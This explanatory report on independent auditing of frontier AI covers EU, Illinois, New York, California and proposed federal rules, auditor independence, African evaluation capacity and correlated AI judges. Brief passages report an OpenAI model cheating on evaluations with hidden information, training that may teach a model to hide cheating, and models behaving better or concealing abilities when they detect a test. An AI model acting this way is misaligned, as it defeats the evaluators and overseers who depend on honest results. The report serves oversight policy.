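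Publishing audit results is harder for frontier models, because a full account of how a model helped testers break into a network might help someone commit a crime. Selection rates may embarrass an employer, but they don't carry that risk. A frontier developer would probably need to give the regulator a complete report and publish a redacted one.

The impact ratio has no good equivalent for the gravest risks from frontier models. An auditor can calculate the ratio from records of thousands of past decisions, without running the tool, and another auditor can check the arithmetic. No such records exist for catastrophes that have never happened. Auditors of frontier models are more like the auditors of European platforms, who had to judge whether a company had done enough about a risk that nobody could measure well. A lawmaker could set a pass mark for Larkfield's simulated break-ins, but would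 also have to set detailed rules on testing, because Larkfield could otherwise meet the mark by allowing the model fewer attempts.

Yearly audits would also be too slow. A frontier developer may release several models in a year, so by the time an audit appeared, it might describe a model that few people still used. Major releases and large changes in internal use would be better triggers for a new audit than a yearly schedule.

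Regulators of frontier AI will also need staff who can tell a good audit from a bad one. New York's department missed at least 16 potential problems in audits that consist mainly of short tables of percentages. A report on whether training taught a model to hide its cheating would be far harder to check.

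## What do the new laws on frontier AI audits require, and who oversees the auditors?

In the summer of 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers. In September, California passed two laws to regulate AI auditors, but it still doesn't require any frontier developer to hire one. The European Union expects developers that sign its code of practice to use outside evaluators, with two exceptions.

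### Europe's code and its exceptions

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes any model has if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These developers must test their models and reduce the risks, but the Act doesn't require them to bring in an outsider. That requirement comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, and companies that follow it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

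A signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test its model for each systemic risk, as well as testing it internally, unless one of two exceptions applies. The first applies if the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already been through the process. The second applies if the signatory can't find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

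The first exception lets the developer decide that its model is no more dangerous than the last one, which is one of the things an outside evaluator would check. The second is understandable while evaluators are scarce, but a developer that offers poor terms may get no applicants and so qualify for the exception. Developers do have to justify their use of either exception to the European AI Office.

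To qualify under the code, an evaluator must have expertise and good security, and be willing to protect secrets. The qualifications do not cover financial ties to the developer. The code is better on how developers must treat evaluators. Developers may not store or analyse evaluators' test runs without permission, and evaluators control whether and how their findings are published. After release, developers must also give some outside evaluators free access and must not retaliate against those who follow the code's rules, which is close to the safe harbour that researchers proposed in 2024.

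Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that break the Act. It can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, whether or not the developer signed the code.

### Illinois and New York

The Illinois law, Senate Bill 315, covers frontier developers with revenue of more than $500 million, according to the software company Airia. From 1 January 2028, each must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks the developer's compliance with the act and assesses its internal controls, according to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

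McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains that the auditor and developer can have no financial interest in each other apart from the audit fee, which can't depend on the result. The developer must show the auditor all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published, according to Wilson Sonsini, another law firm. The auditor must follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules. The public gets a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, according to a handout from the technology supplier Carahsoft. The developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards, according to DLA Piper (2026).

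These rights are useful, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and can replace it the next year. Illinois also seems to let the developer judge whether an auditor is competent.

The audit mainly checks compliance, so its value depends on what the developer has to comply with. If Larkfield promises in its published framework to apply safeguards once a model completes half of the simulated break-ins, an auditor can check whether it kept that promise. But she may have no grounds to fail Larkfield for setting the threshold too high. In an audit of adequacy, she would judge whether the framework is good enough to control the risk, which is harder and more useful.

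New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, does not require an audit. Like California's SB 53, it makes large developers describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls this "a self-described policy commitment rather than an affirmative audit mandate". A developer that used no third parties could apparently comply by saying so.

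### California regulates the auditors first

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's two laws on 9 September 2026. Under *SB 813* (2026), as published by GovBuddy, the state's Government Operations Agency must set criteria by 2028 for designating auditors as independent verification organisations. Applicants must submit the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. They may charge the company they assess a market-rate fee, but the fee can't depend on the result and the company can't control them. The law expressly makes hiring a verification organisation voluntary.

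*AB 1405* (2026), as published by CalMatters, creates a public register of auditors. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may audit the controls that AI companies need to comply with state law. Auditors may not review their own work or look for a job with the client during the audit. They also may not audit a matter for which they had material responsibility as the client's employee in the previous 12 months. The enacted law omits an earlier version's 12-month ban on joining the client after the audit.

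The ban on job talks would cover the METR evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic while assessing it, if that assessment counted as an audit under the law. It might not, because no state law required the assessment. AB 1405 also requires auditors to describe the limits of their work and any gaps in their access, but only in a report to the client, which neither the auditor nor the client has to publish.

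On 18 September, Newsom ordered officials to carry out both laws sooner and to convene experts on next steps. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) lists the ideas for the experts to consider. One would require frontier companies to embed a designated verifier on site. Another would apply a verifier's standards to checks of the safety frameworks and risk assessments that companies file with the state.

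The report by the four experts, Alondra Nelson, Rob Reich, Gillian Hadfield and Jason Goldman, came out on 18 November. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), it recommends that the state, instead of the companies, set baseline standards, and that companies undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. This summary comes from the governor's office and does not repeat the proposal to embed verifiers on site, though it would be hard to test a model properly during training from outside the company.

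The experts also want California to license verifiers and revoke the licences of those that lose their independence or expertise. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that they suggest considering whether officials should assign evaluations to auditors, instead of letting companies hire their own. This is their most important idea on independence, because the other American measures all let the developer choose its auditor.

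Newsom's AI safety recommendations have no legal force. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

### The FRONTIER Act

As introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create two kinds of outside check. Developers that spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and earned more than $50 million would need a yearly compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. Those that spent at least $10 billion and earned more than $5 billion would also need a federally licensed verifier to assess whether they manage catastrophic risk adequately. The verifier would report at least every six months, and its work would cover models the company uses only internally.

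The bill defines "adequate" to mean that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This would make a private firm weigh a product's value against a chance of many deaths, which is a political judgement as well as a technical one. An Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks and for the assessments, but the verifier would still have a lot of discretion.

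The bill also sets rules for what happens to the verifier's reports:

- The verifier would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't soften it first.
- The developer would have 14 days to say how it would fix the faults, and the verifier would have another seven to judge whether that was enough.
- If a federal or participating state attorney general thought a redaction too broad, the Under Secretary could read the full text and would have to rule within 30 days.

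This would provide the neutral decision on redactions that METR and Transluce lack. However, the bill doesn't let the verifier or the public ask for a ruling, and it makes the developer responsible for publishing the report. These rules also don't give outside critics a way to challenge the verifier's findings.

Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the bill on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. Trahan's office said the bill would bring the California, New York and Illinois frontier safety laws under federal control.

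Democrats then won both chambers in the midterm elections. Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would override only weaker state laws and add audits of AI systems that help build new models. If the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, a member will have to reintroduce it.

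| | Developers covered | What is assessed | Independence test | Access and publication | Penalties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act and code** | Those with models presumed to carry systemic risk | Each systemic risk, with two exceptions | Evaluators must be independent, but the qualifications don't mention money | Adequate access. Reports go to the AI Office, and evaluators control publication | For breaking the Act, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties in August 2025, fines in August 2026 |
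| **Illinois SB 315** | Revenue over $500 million | Compliance and internal controls, yearly | No financial interest except a fee that doesn't depend on the result | Unredacted material. Summary and redacted report within 30 days | Include $1,000 a day for not filing a disclosure statement | Audits from January 2028 |
| **California SB 813** | None has to take part | Verifiers' fitness for designation | No control by the client, and no fee that depends on the result | Verifiers report to the state each year on their methods and funding | Suspension or loss of designation | Criteria by January 2028 |
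| **California AB 1405** | None has to take part | Compliance with other state laws | No interest likely to impair judgement, no job talks, and a 12-month gap | Report to the client only | Removal from the register | January 2029 |
| **New York RAISE Act** | Revenue over $500 million | No audit required | None | Developers publish how they use third parties | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |
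| **FRONTIER Act (bill)** | Two tiers, by revenue and AI spending | Compliance yearly, and adequacy every six months for the top tier | No financial interest for auditors. Verifiers must show independence from the AI industry | Unredacted material. Summary and redacted report within 30 days | Up to $1 million per violation per day | At least a year after enactment |

Nearly 30 countries have backed a joint statement calling for independent AI evaluations, Jefferson Public Radio reports, citing Finland's foreign ministry. The statement does not give evaluators a right of access. David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the United Nations, thinks mid-sized countries and California could use their combined economic influence to persuade the largest companies to follow such guidelines. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology expects an international framework to be very hard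 to build until the United States has its own.

### Who would catch a lenient auditor?

Suppose Larkfield hires an invented firm called Tarrant to audit it. In its framework, Larkfield promises to test thoroughly and to add safeguards if the model completes half of the 40 simulated break-ins. Tarrant repeats Larkfield's test with one attempt per task, finds that the model completes 30 per cent, and reports that Larkfield has complied. With three attempts per task, the model would have completed 60 per cent. Tarrant's staff suspect this but don't report it, because they want Larkfield to hire them again next year.

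A register would show who Tarrant is and which standards it claims to follow. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognised standards where appropriate ones exist, but no standard yet sets the number of attempts, so Tarrant may not have broken any rule. The state would most likely find out through a complaint from one of Tarrant's employees, whom the law protects from retaliation. A rival evaluator could also complain if it saw the report, but Tarrant gives the report only to Larkfield.

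Accreditation goes further, because an accreditation body checks an auditor's staff, equipment and procedures against a standard, such as the international one for testing laboratories, and returns periodically to check again. It would probably object if Tarrant had no written method for drawing out a model's abilities. If Tarrant had a good method but ignored it for Larkfield, the accreditation body would notice only if it happened to examine that job.

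A licensing body can examine an auditor's method before any audit. Under the FRONTIER Act, Tarrant would have to submit its tests and metrics, and officials would have to find every part of its plan adequate. A capable official would ask about the single attempt. If Tarrant promised three attempts and someone discovered that it had made only one, it could lose its licence.

Professional codes apply to individuals. Accountants, for example, must exercise due care, and their profession can discipline them if they don't. AB 1405 relies on this by letting accountants follow their own profession's rules on independence instead of the new ones. Tarrant's lead auditor might refuse to sign if she could lose her right to practise. But AI evaluators have no comparable profession yet, and a disciplinary panel would need some agreement on how much testing due care requires.

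Liability applies only after harm occurs. If a criminal used the model to shut down a hospital's network, the hospital could try to sue Tarrant for carelessness, but the suit would fail under the FRONTIER Act. The bill makes licensed verifiers immune from claims over catastrophic risks, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. Some protection is reasonable, because one catastrophe could bankrupt any audit firm and few would enter the market without it. But this immunity also covers ordinary carelessness, so a lenient verifier has much less to lose. A cap on damages would protect verifiers while still leaving them partly liable.

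Inspection is the most likely way to catch Tarrant, because an inspector looks at the audit itself without waiting for a complaint or an accident. The inspector could read Tarrant's records, see that it made only a single attempt, and rerun the tasks with three attempts. Inspection can expose bad audits, but it doesn't prevent them all. America's inspectors of financial auditors still find poor work after two decades.

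The FRONTIER Act would let officials order a new assessment at any time to reproduce a verifier's findings. They might never use this power unless the law sets a minimum number of checks. If six companies were in the top tier and each received two reports a year, officials would have only 12 reports a year to check. They could rerun an important test from every report, whereas inspectors of financial audits have to take samples.

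### Should verifiers compete?

Supporters of licensed verifiers argue that legislators can't write good tests into law because the technology changes too fast. The policy nonprofit Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, wants the government to set the goal and private verifiers to compete over how to measure it. Fathom (2026) welcomed the FRONTIER Act because it would let verifiers improve their methods and let the government revoke a verifier's licence when its work fails in practice. Private firms can also raise money and hire faster than most public agencies, which matters because so few people can do the work.

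The FRONTIER Act would let verifiers hire specialist subcontractors. The duty to be assessed would begin only after officials had licensed a verifier with the capacity to take clients. Congress would get a yearly report on whether there were enough verifiers and whether they were independent of the industry.

Critics fear that verifiers will compete by being lenient. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told Jefferson Public Radio that AI audits could repeat the mistakes of bond rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could shop for the rating they wanted. The bill does not stop a developer from switching to a more lenient licensed verifier.

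Fathom proposes holding verifiers accountable for real-world outcomes, which would work well for common harms but poorly for catastrophes. Suppose a strict verifier's clients have a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe each year, and a lenient verifier's clients have a 2 per cent chance. After five years, the strict verifier has about a 95 per cent chance of a clean record (0.99⁵), and the lenient one has about a 90 per cent chance (0.98⁵). Regulators could learn very little from comparing their records, so they would have to inspect the verifiers' work.

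Another objection is that passing an assessment could protect a developer in court. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* reports that an early version of SB 813 contained a legal presumption that might have shielded developers of certified models. This would have given Larkfield even more reason to look for a lenient verifier and made it harder for the hospital to recover its losses. The enacted law removed most of this danger by making an audit that follows a recognised standard relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit. The FRONTIER Act's immunity covers the verifier but not the developer it assessed.

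Critics also worry that AI companies will shape the rules. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a July 2026 version of SB 813 would have given companies seats on a state commission. The final law has no commission, but the working groups that help identify standards must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. The state need only consult consumer, labour and civil society groups "as appropriate". The state needs the engineers' knowledge, and competitors may expose each other's self-serving proposals. But the companies share an interest in cheap tests, so the people who bear the risk should also have guaranteed places in the working groups.

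The idea's origins add to this worry, though they don't make the idea wrong. In 2019, Hadfield, one of California's four experts, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed licensed private regulators for AI. Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, told Saxena that both large developers and safety advocates support third-party auditing. But the two groups may support different things, and a developer that supports auditing in general may not accept an auditor it didn't choose.

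### Does a legal duty make assessments worse?

O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues warn in guidelines for policymakers that organisations assessed only to satisfy a law tend to do the minimum. O'Shaughnessy told Jefferson Public Radio that a legal duty can also make it harder for assessors to get the cooperation they need for deeper changes. New York City's hiring law gives this some support, because employers published short tables of ratios and had no duty to act on them.

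One argument for requiring audits by law is that a reluctant company may otherwise never let an assessor in. Anthropic and OpenAI volunteered for embedded evaluation under heavy public pressure, and either can end it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator who worked on both California laws, thinks voluntary testing can be a performance to reassure the public, and that strong legal requirements can prevent this.

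Both effects are probably real, but at different companies. A legal duty helps most with developers that would otherwise refuse, and may do some harm at a willing developer if its lawyers start to treat the legal minimum as the target. Reluctant developers matter more for public safety, because good evaluations at Anthropic do not make a rival's untested model safer.

The law can also discourage developers from doing the minimum by letting the assessor decide how much work is enough. Under the FRONTIER Act, the verifier could report more often than every six months if it thought the risks required more frequent reports, and would have to disclose any material limit on its access. How well this works depends on the verifier, and unless officials assign one, a developer that wants to do the minimum will look for a verifier that asks for little.

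## Where are these conditions hardest to establish?

An audit law achieves little where nobody can do the audit or where the developer is outside the law's jurisdiction. Funding would help most in countries without their own computing power, and law where companies or governments keep their systems secret. The hardest problems with AI systems that audit other AI systems need research.

### Countries without their own infrastructure

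Evaluators in poorer countries often lack operational independence because somebody else owns the computers and decides who may use the model. Adan and colleagues study this with a framework of four dimensions:

- **Power.** Who decides what to test and how to score it (design authority)? Who controls the computing power, data, funding and model access (infrastructure authority)?
- **Access.** On what terms can evaluators use these resources, and for how long?
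- **Adequacy.** Is the evaluation rigorous, and does it suit the place where people will use the system?
- **Independence.** Can the evaluators work, publish and continue without anyone's approval?

A review of public documents dated between November 2022 and December 2025 found twelve African projects with enough detail to classify. It calls a project extractive if outsiders control the infrastructure and most or all of the design, and dependent if Africans design the evaluation but don't control the infrastructure it runs on. In projects with constrained independence, Africans control the design and at least part of the infrastructure but have too little money or staff to expand.

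| Project | Type | Design authority | Infrastructure authority | Independence of African participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint test in ten languages (Kenya's part) | Extractive | Outsiders | Outsiders | None |
| Joint test of AI agents (Kenya's part) | Extractive | Shared | Outsiders | Minimal |
| Georgia Tech and Google study of herbal medicine | Extractive | Outsiders | Outsiders | Not assessed |
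| Barcelona study of fetal ultrasound | Extractive | Outsiders | Outsiders | Not assessed |
| Uhura, science and truthfulness in six languages | Dependent | African | Outsiders | Partial |
| AfroBench, 64 languages | Dependent | African | Outsiders | Partial |
| IrokoBench, 17 languages | Dependent | African | Outsiders | Partial |
| Qhala's critique of an OpenAI medical benchmark | Dependent | African | None used | Of the critique only |
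| Rwandan-led review of AI in universities | Dependent | African | None used | Of the analysis only |
| Lelapa AI's language model, South Africa | Constrained | African | Shared | Partial |
| Sunbird AI's speech recognition study, Uganda | Constrained | African | African | High |
| SAfriSenti, the mood of tweets in five languages | Constrained | African | African | High |

Lack of hardware was not always the obstacle. Hospitals in five African countries supplied scans from 120 patients for the Barcelona study, and ten people at African institutions became co-authors for collecting them. All the analysis ran in Spain on a single consumer graphics card. Sunbird used about 20 hours of high-end processor time, which would cost about $60 at an assumed rent of $3 an hour. Tests of frontier models cost far more. Each run of OpenAI's Astra that ARC Prize published cost over $17,000.

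Adan and colleagues acknowledge that infrastructure and independence are linked partly by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. They also treat a charity's grant as the evaluator's own resource, but not a company's free computing credits, because the company can withdraw them. This distinction is sensible, although Sunbird's grant will also run out.

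Adan and colleagues also looked at three joint tests by the international network of government AI institutes to find out whether poverty alone explained the pattern. Most of the network's ten members are from rich countries. A pilot in November 2024 tested Meta's Llama 3.1. An exercise in February 2025 covered ten languages and cybersecurity, and one in July 2025 tested AI agents for data leaks, fraud and hacking. Singapore and the United Kingdom have a recorded role in all three tests, and the other eight institutes each have a recorded role in two.

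| Recorded part in the exercises | Institutes | Led or designed new parts |
|---|---|---|
| Led and ran models in all three | Singapore and the United Kingdom | In all three |
| Led and ran models in one | The United States and Japan | In one |
| Ran models but never led | Australia (in two exercises), France, South Korea and the EU AI Office (in one each) | Australia and France in two, South Korea in one, the EU AI Office in none |
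| Neither led nor ran models | Canada and Kenya | Kenya in one, Canada in none |

In the February exercise, Kenya's institute checked and analysed answers in Kiswahili. In July it also built ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them on its own platform and scored them with its own tools. Kenyan staff co-authored both reports. Adan and colleagues conclude that taking part in an evaluation does not by itself give participants authority over it. Canada's record suggests that rich countries can also take part without gaining that authority.

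Documents can't show whether Canada or Kenya wanted a larger role, because a sensible division of labour would look the same in them as exclusion. The reports may also describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's, and the pilot report names only its three leaders.

Adan and colleagues also note that in July the automated scorers were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, whose speakers have little or no control over the tools. They don't claim that this lack of control caused the errors. The February results fit the pattern less well, because the scorer disagreed with human reviewers most often in Japanese (18.9 per cent of the time), even though Japan helped lead that exercise.

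Money could solve much of this if it lasted several years and came with the right to run tests and publish separately. Adan and colleagues want every participant in a joint test to lead at least one part of it and have direct access to the models. The language tests used models whose weights anyone can download, so Kenya needed computers and staff but no developer's permission. Money isn't enough for closed models, because the developer must grant access and a country with a small market has little power to demand it.

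### A small and young profession

When there are few evaluators, a regulator has hardly anyone to assign to a developer, and there may be no rival evaluator to check a disputed finding. Anthropic and OpenAI are relying on "a handful of small third-party groups", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). METR had 20 employees in March 2024, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, and still has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Anthropic and OpenAI each employ thousands of people. In a company of 3,000, METR's six embedded evaluators would be one for every 500 employees. Many of those employees do work that safety evaluators don't need to examine, but the company's AI agents also produce work that somebody should check.

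Evaluators also have too few methods for evaluating the systems companies now build. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that evaluations are becoming less accurate as AI systems become more complex, because a group of agents can vary in many more ways than a single model.

Audits of how the parts of a system work together are especially undeveloped. A hospital, for example, might need to know whether its software passes patient records correctly to a diagnostic model and whether doctors understand the model's answer. Aviation has audited such connections since the 1960s, using independent auditors with certified training. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, screened 4,259 documents and found 58 on audits of this kind for AI. Most of these audits lacked an external, independent auditor, and nearly three-quarters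 used an internal approach. Over half of the documents did not clearly identify the auditor, and fewer than 5 per cent cited an established standard.

About two-thirds of the 58 documents only proposed or outlined an audit, so the figures reflect plans more than practice. The researchers also searched academic databases in November 2024, before much of the recent work by specialist evaluators. Still, most of the documents surprisingly did not include an independent auditor, even though that is easy to do in a plan. Davis and colleagues suggest that restricted access was one reason, since insiders already have the data and the models.

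More money would help only slowly, because METR has struggled to hire even with ample funds. Researchers have to develop methods that evaluators can teach, and professional bodies then have to turn them into training and standards. Legal deadlines can create steady demand for auditors, but they can also force developers to hire poor ones. Illinois's first audits are due from January 2028, which leaves about a year to train people for them.

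### Military systems and models kept inside the company

Secrecy mainly damages contestability. A defence ministry can test a system thoroughly, but academics and journalists can't examine the test or object to its assumptions. Davis and colleagues note that military software projects use audits to check how subcontractors' parts fit together, so secrecy doesn't rule out auditing. But a ministry that wants to use a weapon soon has its own reason to accept a favourable result.

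Ordinary AI law may not help, since the EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A legislature could appoint auditors with security clearance who answer to it and not to the ministry being audited. The US Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, already audits weapons programmes and publishes versions of sensitive reports with the secret details removed. In AI audits, a second cleared team could also argue against the first team's findings. The public would still have to trust both teams, but the ministry would no longer judge its own tests.

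Secrecy around models that a company uses only internally is easier to reduce. These models can be risky before customers see them, because they may have wide access to the company's code and computers. OpenAI's embedded assessments focus on models in training and internal use, according to thezvi, so some outsiders now see these models. But OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo Research because of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection", Mother Jones reports, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models.

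A blanket ban on publication seems hard to justify. Business Standard, relaying Business Insider, reports that METR found an unreleased OpenAI model repeatedly cheating on difficult evaluations by using hidden information. The public could learn about this behaviour without learning how OpenAI built the model.

Only law can reliably give evaluators access to internal models, because a company can admit evaluators one year and turn them away the next. The law would have to require an assessment when a company starts using a powerful model internally, since an assessment at release would miss models that the company never releases. It could also allow evaluators to publish their findings after a set period, perhaps six months, with dangerous details removed.

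### Developers outside the voluntary arrangements

Embedded evaluation depends on pledges that most developers haven't made. All six companies that signed the White House Accord are American, and the stronger pledges in September came only from Anthropic and OpenAI. The Chinese developer Zhipu signed the voluntary Seoul commitments in 2024, but those let companies decide how far to involve outsiders.

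China's government does check Chinese developers. Verma and colleagues describe rules in force since August 2023 that provide for security assessments and inspections of generative AI services with significant public influence, and for records about AI systems and their data. A state inspector can be independent of the company but still has to follow the government's priorities, which in China centre on national security and may not cover a foreign hospital's concerns.

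Several Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, and some American and European companies publish their models' weights. Published weights make many checks easier. An evaluator with enough computing power can inspect the model, fine-tune it, and repeat another evaluator's test on exactly the same version. The developer can't close her account or quietly change the model during the test. If the invented developer Larkfield published its weights, a critic could repeat the 40 simulated break-ins, with three attempts at each, without asking permission.

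But she would not learn from the weights that two stages of Larkfield's training had penalised talk of cheating, which tests Larkfield had left out of its announcement, or whether it was using a more capable model internally. To find out, she would need training records and interviews with staff, just as she would at a closed developer.

Outsiders also get this access too late to influence the release. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can train away the model's refusals, so a good result on the original version would be weak evidence that criminals can't misuse it. An evaluator should also test the model after trying to remove its safeguards.

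Governments can regulate some of these developers through the markets where they sell. The AI Act applies to foreign companies that put their systems on the EU market, but fining a company with no staff or property there would be hard. Davis and colleagues criticise the light duties on open-source developers, which leave businesses that build on their models poorly equipped to check what they have inherited. The Act's exemptions for open-source models do not cover those with systemic risk, so the most powerful ones must still meet its main safety duties.

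Governments could also require the cloud companies and large businesses that run these models to use only versions with a published evaluation. Charities or governments could pay for the tests without the developer's agreement. Neither step would give evaluators access to the training records, so they should say clearly which claims they could not check.

### When the auditor is an AI system

AI agents did much of the reading in the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Such agents make the shortage of evaluators less severe, but they may share the weaknesses of the system they are checking. The grades of independence proposed in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* take account of this:

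| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What auditor and audited system share | What the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators | The same model, tools and hosting | The system's own account |
| 1 | Another team with the same managers | Tools, safeguards or hosting, with different versions of the model | Logs that the operator or provider could alter |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited party pays | At most a cloud service | Signed records with outside witnesses, which expose later changes |
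| 3 | A body that a third party appoints and pays | No AI component, and the auditor gets its data separately | Records from secure hardware, which also expose invented entries |

An audit's overall grade is its lowest grade, so even an auditor appointed by a regulator would get 0 if it used the audited company's own model and relied on that model's account of its own actions. If either side refused to disclose which model it used, the audit could get at most 1 for what the two sides share. A named human would have to sign the final opinion.

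Ghanem and Al-Bander, who wrote the proposal, used a mathematical model to compare different kinds of audit. An outside firm using the audited system's model family caught and reported 8.9 per cent of the faults the system had missed, in the type of fault it handled worst. An internal team with a different model and tamper-proof records caught and reported 51.6 per cent. This suggests that changing the auditor's AI model can matter more than changing the firm.

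The paper uses assumed inputs and warns that its results are not evidence about any real agent. It assumes that an internal team would report 60 per cent of the faults it caught, and an outside firm 90 per cent. By the same arithmetic, the internal team would lose its advantage only if it reported fewer than about 10 per cent. A team whose managers routinely suppressed bad news might report that few, but the internal team would keep its advantage even under fairly pessimistic assumptions about internal audits.

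Using several AI judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent, because they tend to make the same mistakes. If *n* equally reliable judges make errors with an average correlation of *ρ*, they are worth about *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and found an average error correlation of 0.391. The nine models were therefore worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent judges.

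*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for products in online shops, found a correlation of 0.34 between judges from different model families and 0.53 between judges from the same family. With those figures, the formula gives:

| AI judges | Worth if errors are independent | Worth at a correlation of 0.34 | Worth at a correlation of 0.53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 9 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
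| 21 | 21 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 2.9 | 1.9 |

Three judges from different families are therefore about as useful as 21 from the same family. Agreement among AI judges can also mislead. In Kohli's test, all nine judges gave the same answer to 319 of 1,000 questions, and that answer was wrong about 9 per cent of the time. If their errors had been independent, a unanimous answer would almost never have been wrong.

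A panel can still be worth having. The panel in *SynthAVE* was more accurate than any of its judges, though the one in Kohli's test was hardly more accurate than its best member. Neither study involved safety audits, where judges' errors could be more or less correlated. Researchers could measure this by planting known faults in a system and recording which auditors miss the same ones. Until they do, evaluators can use judges from different model families, rely on fixed rules where those can settle the question, and have a person recheck a random sample. Laws or standards could require audit reports to name the AI models used, so that critics can see what the auditor shares with the system it examined.

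### When the model recognises a test

A model that recognises it is being tested may behave better than it does in ordinary use, or hide what it can do. An evaluator that takes no money from the developer, sees every file and publishes every result might still learn only how the model behaves when it detects a test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is "very difficult" to make sure that results are informative about behaviour outside the tested setting.

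No rule about funding, access or publication prevents a model from behaving differently when it notices a test. Researchers can make tests look more like ordinary work, or search a model's internal workings for signs that it has noticed a test, but neither method is reliable yet. Evaluators can also compare test results with records of real use, if the developer shares them, and treat any difference as a warning. A match would be reassuring about everyday work, but it would not show what the model would do in a dangerous situation that has never come up.
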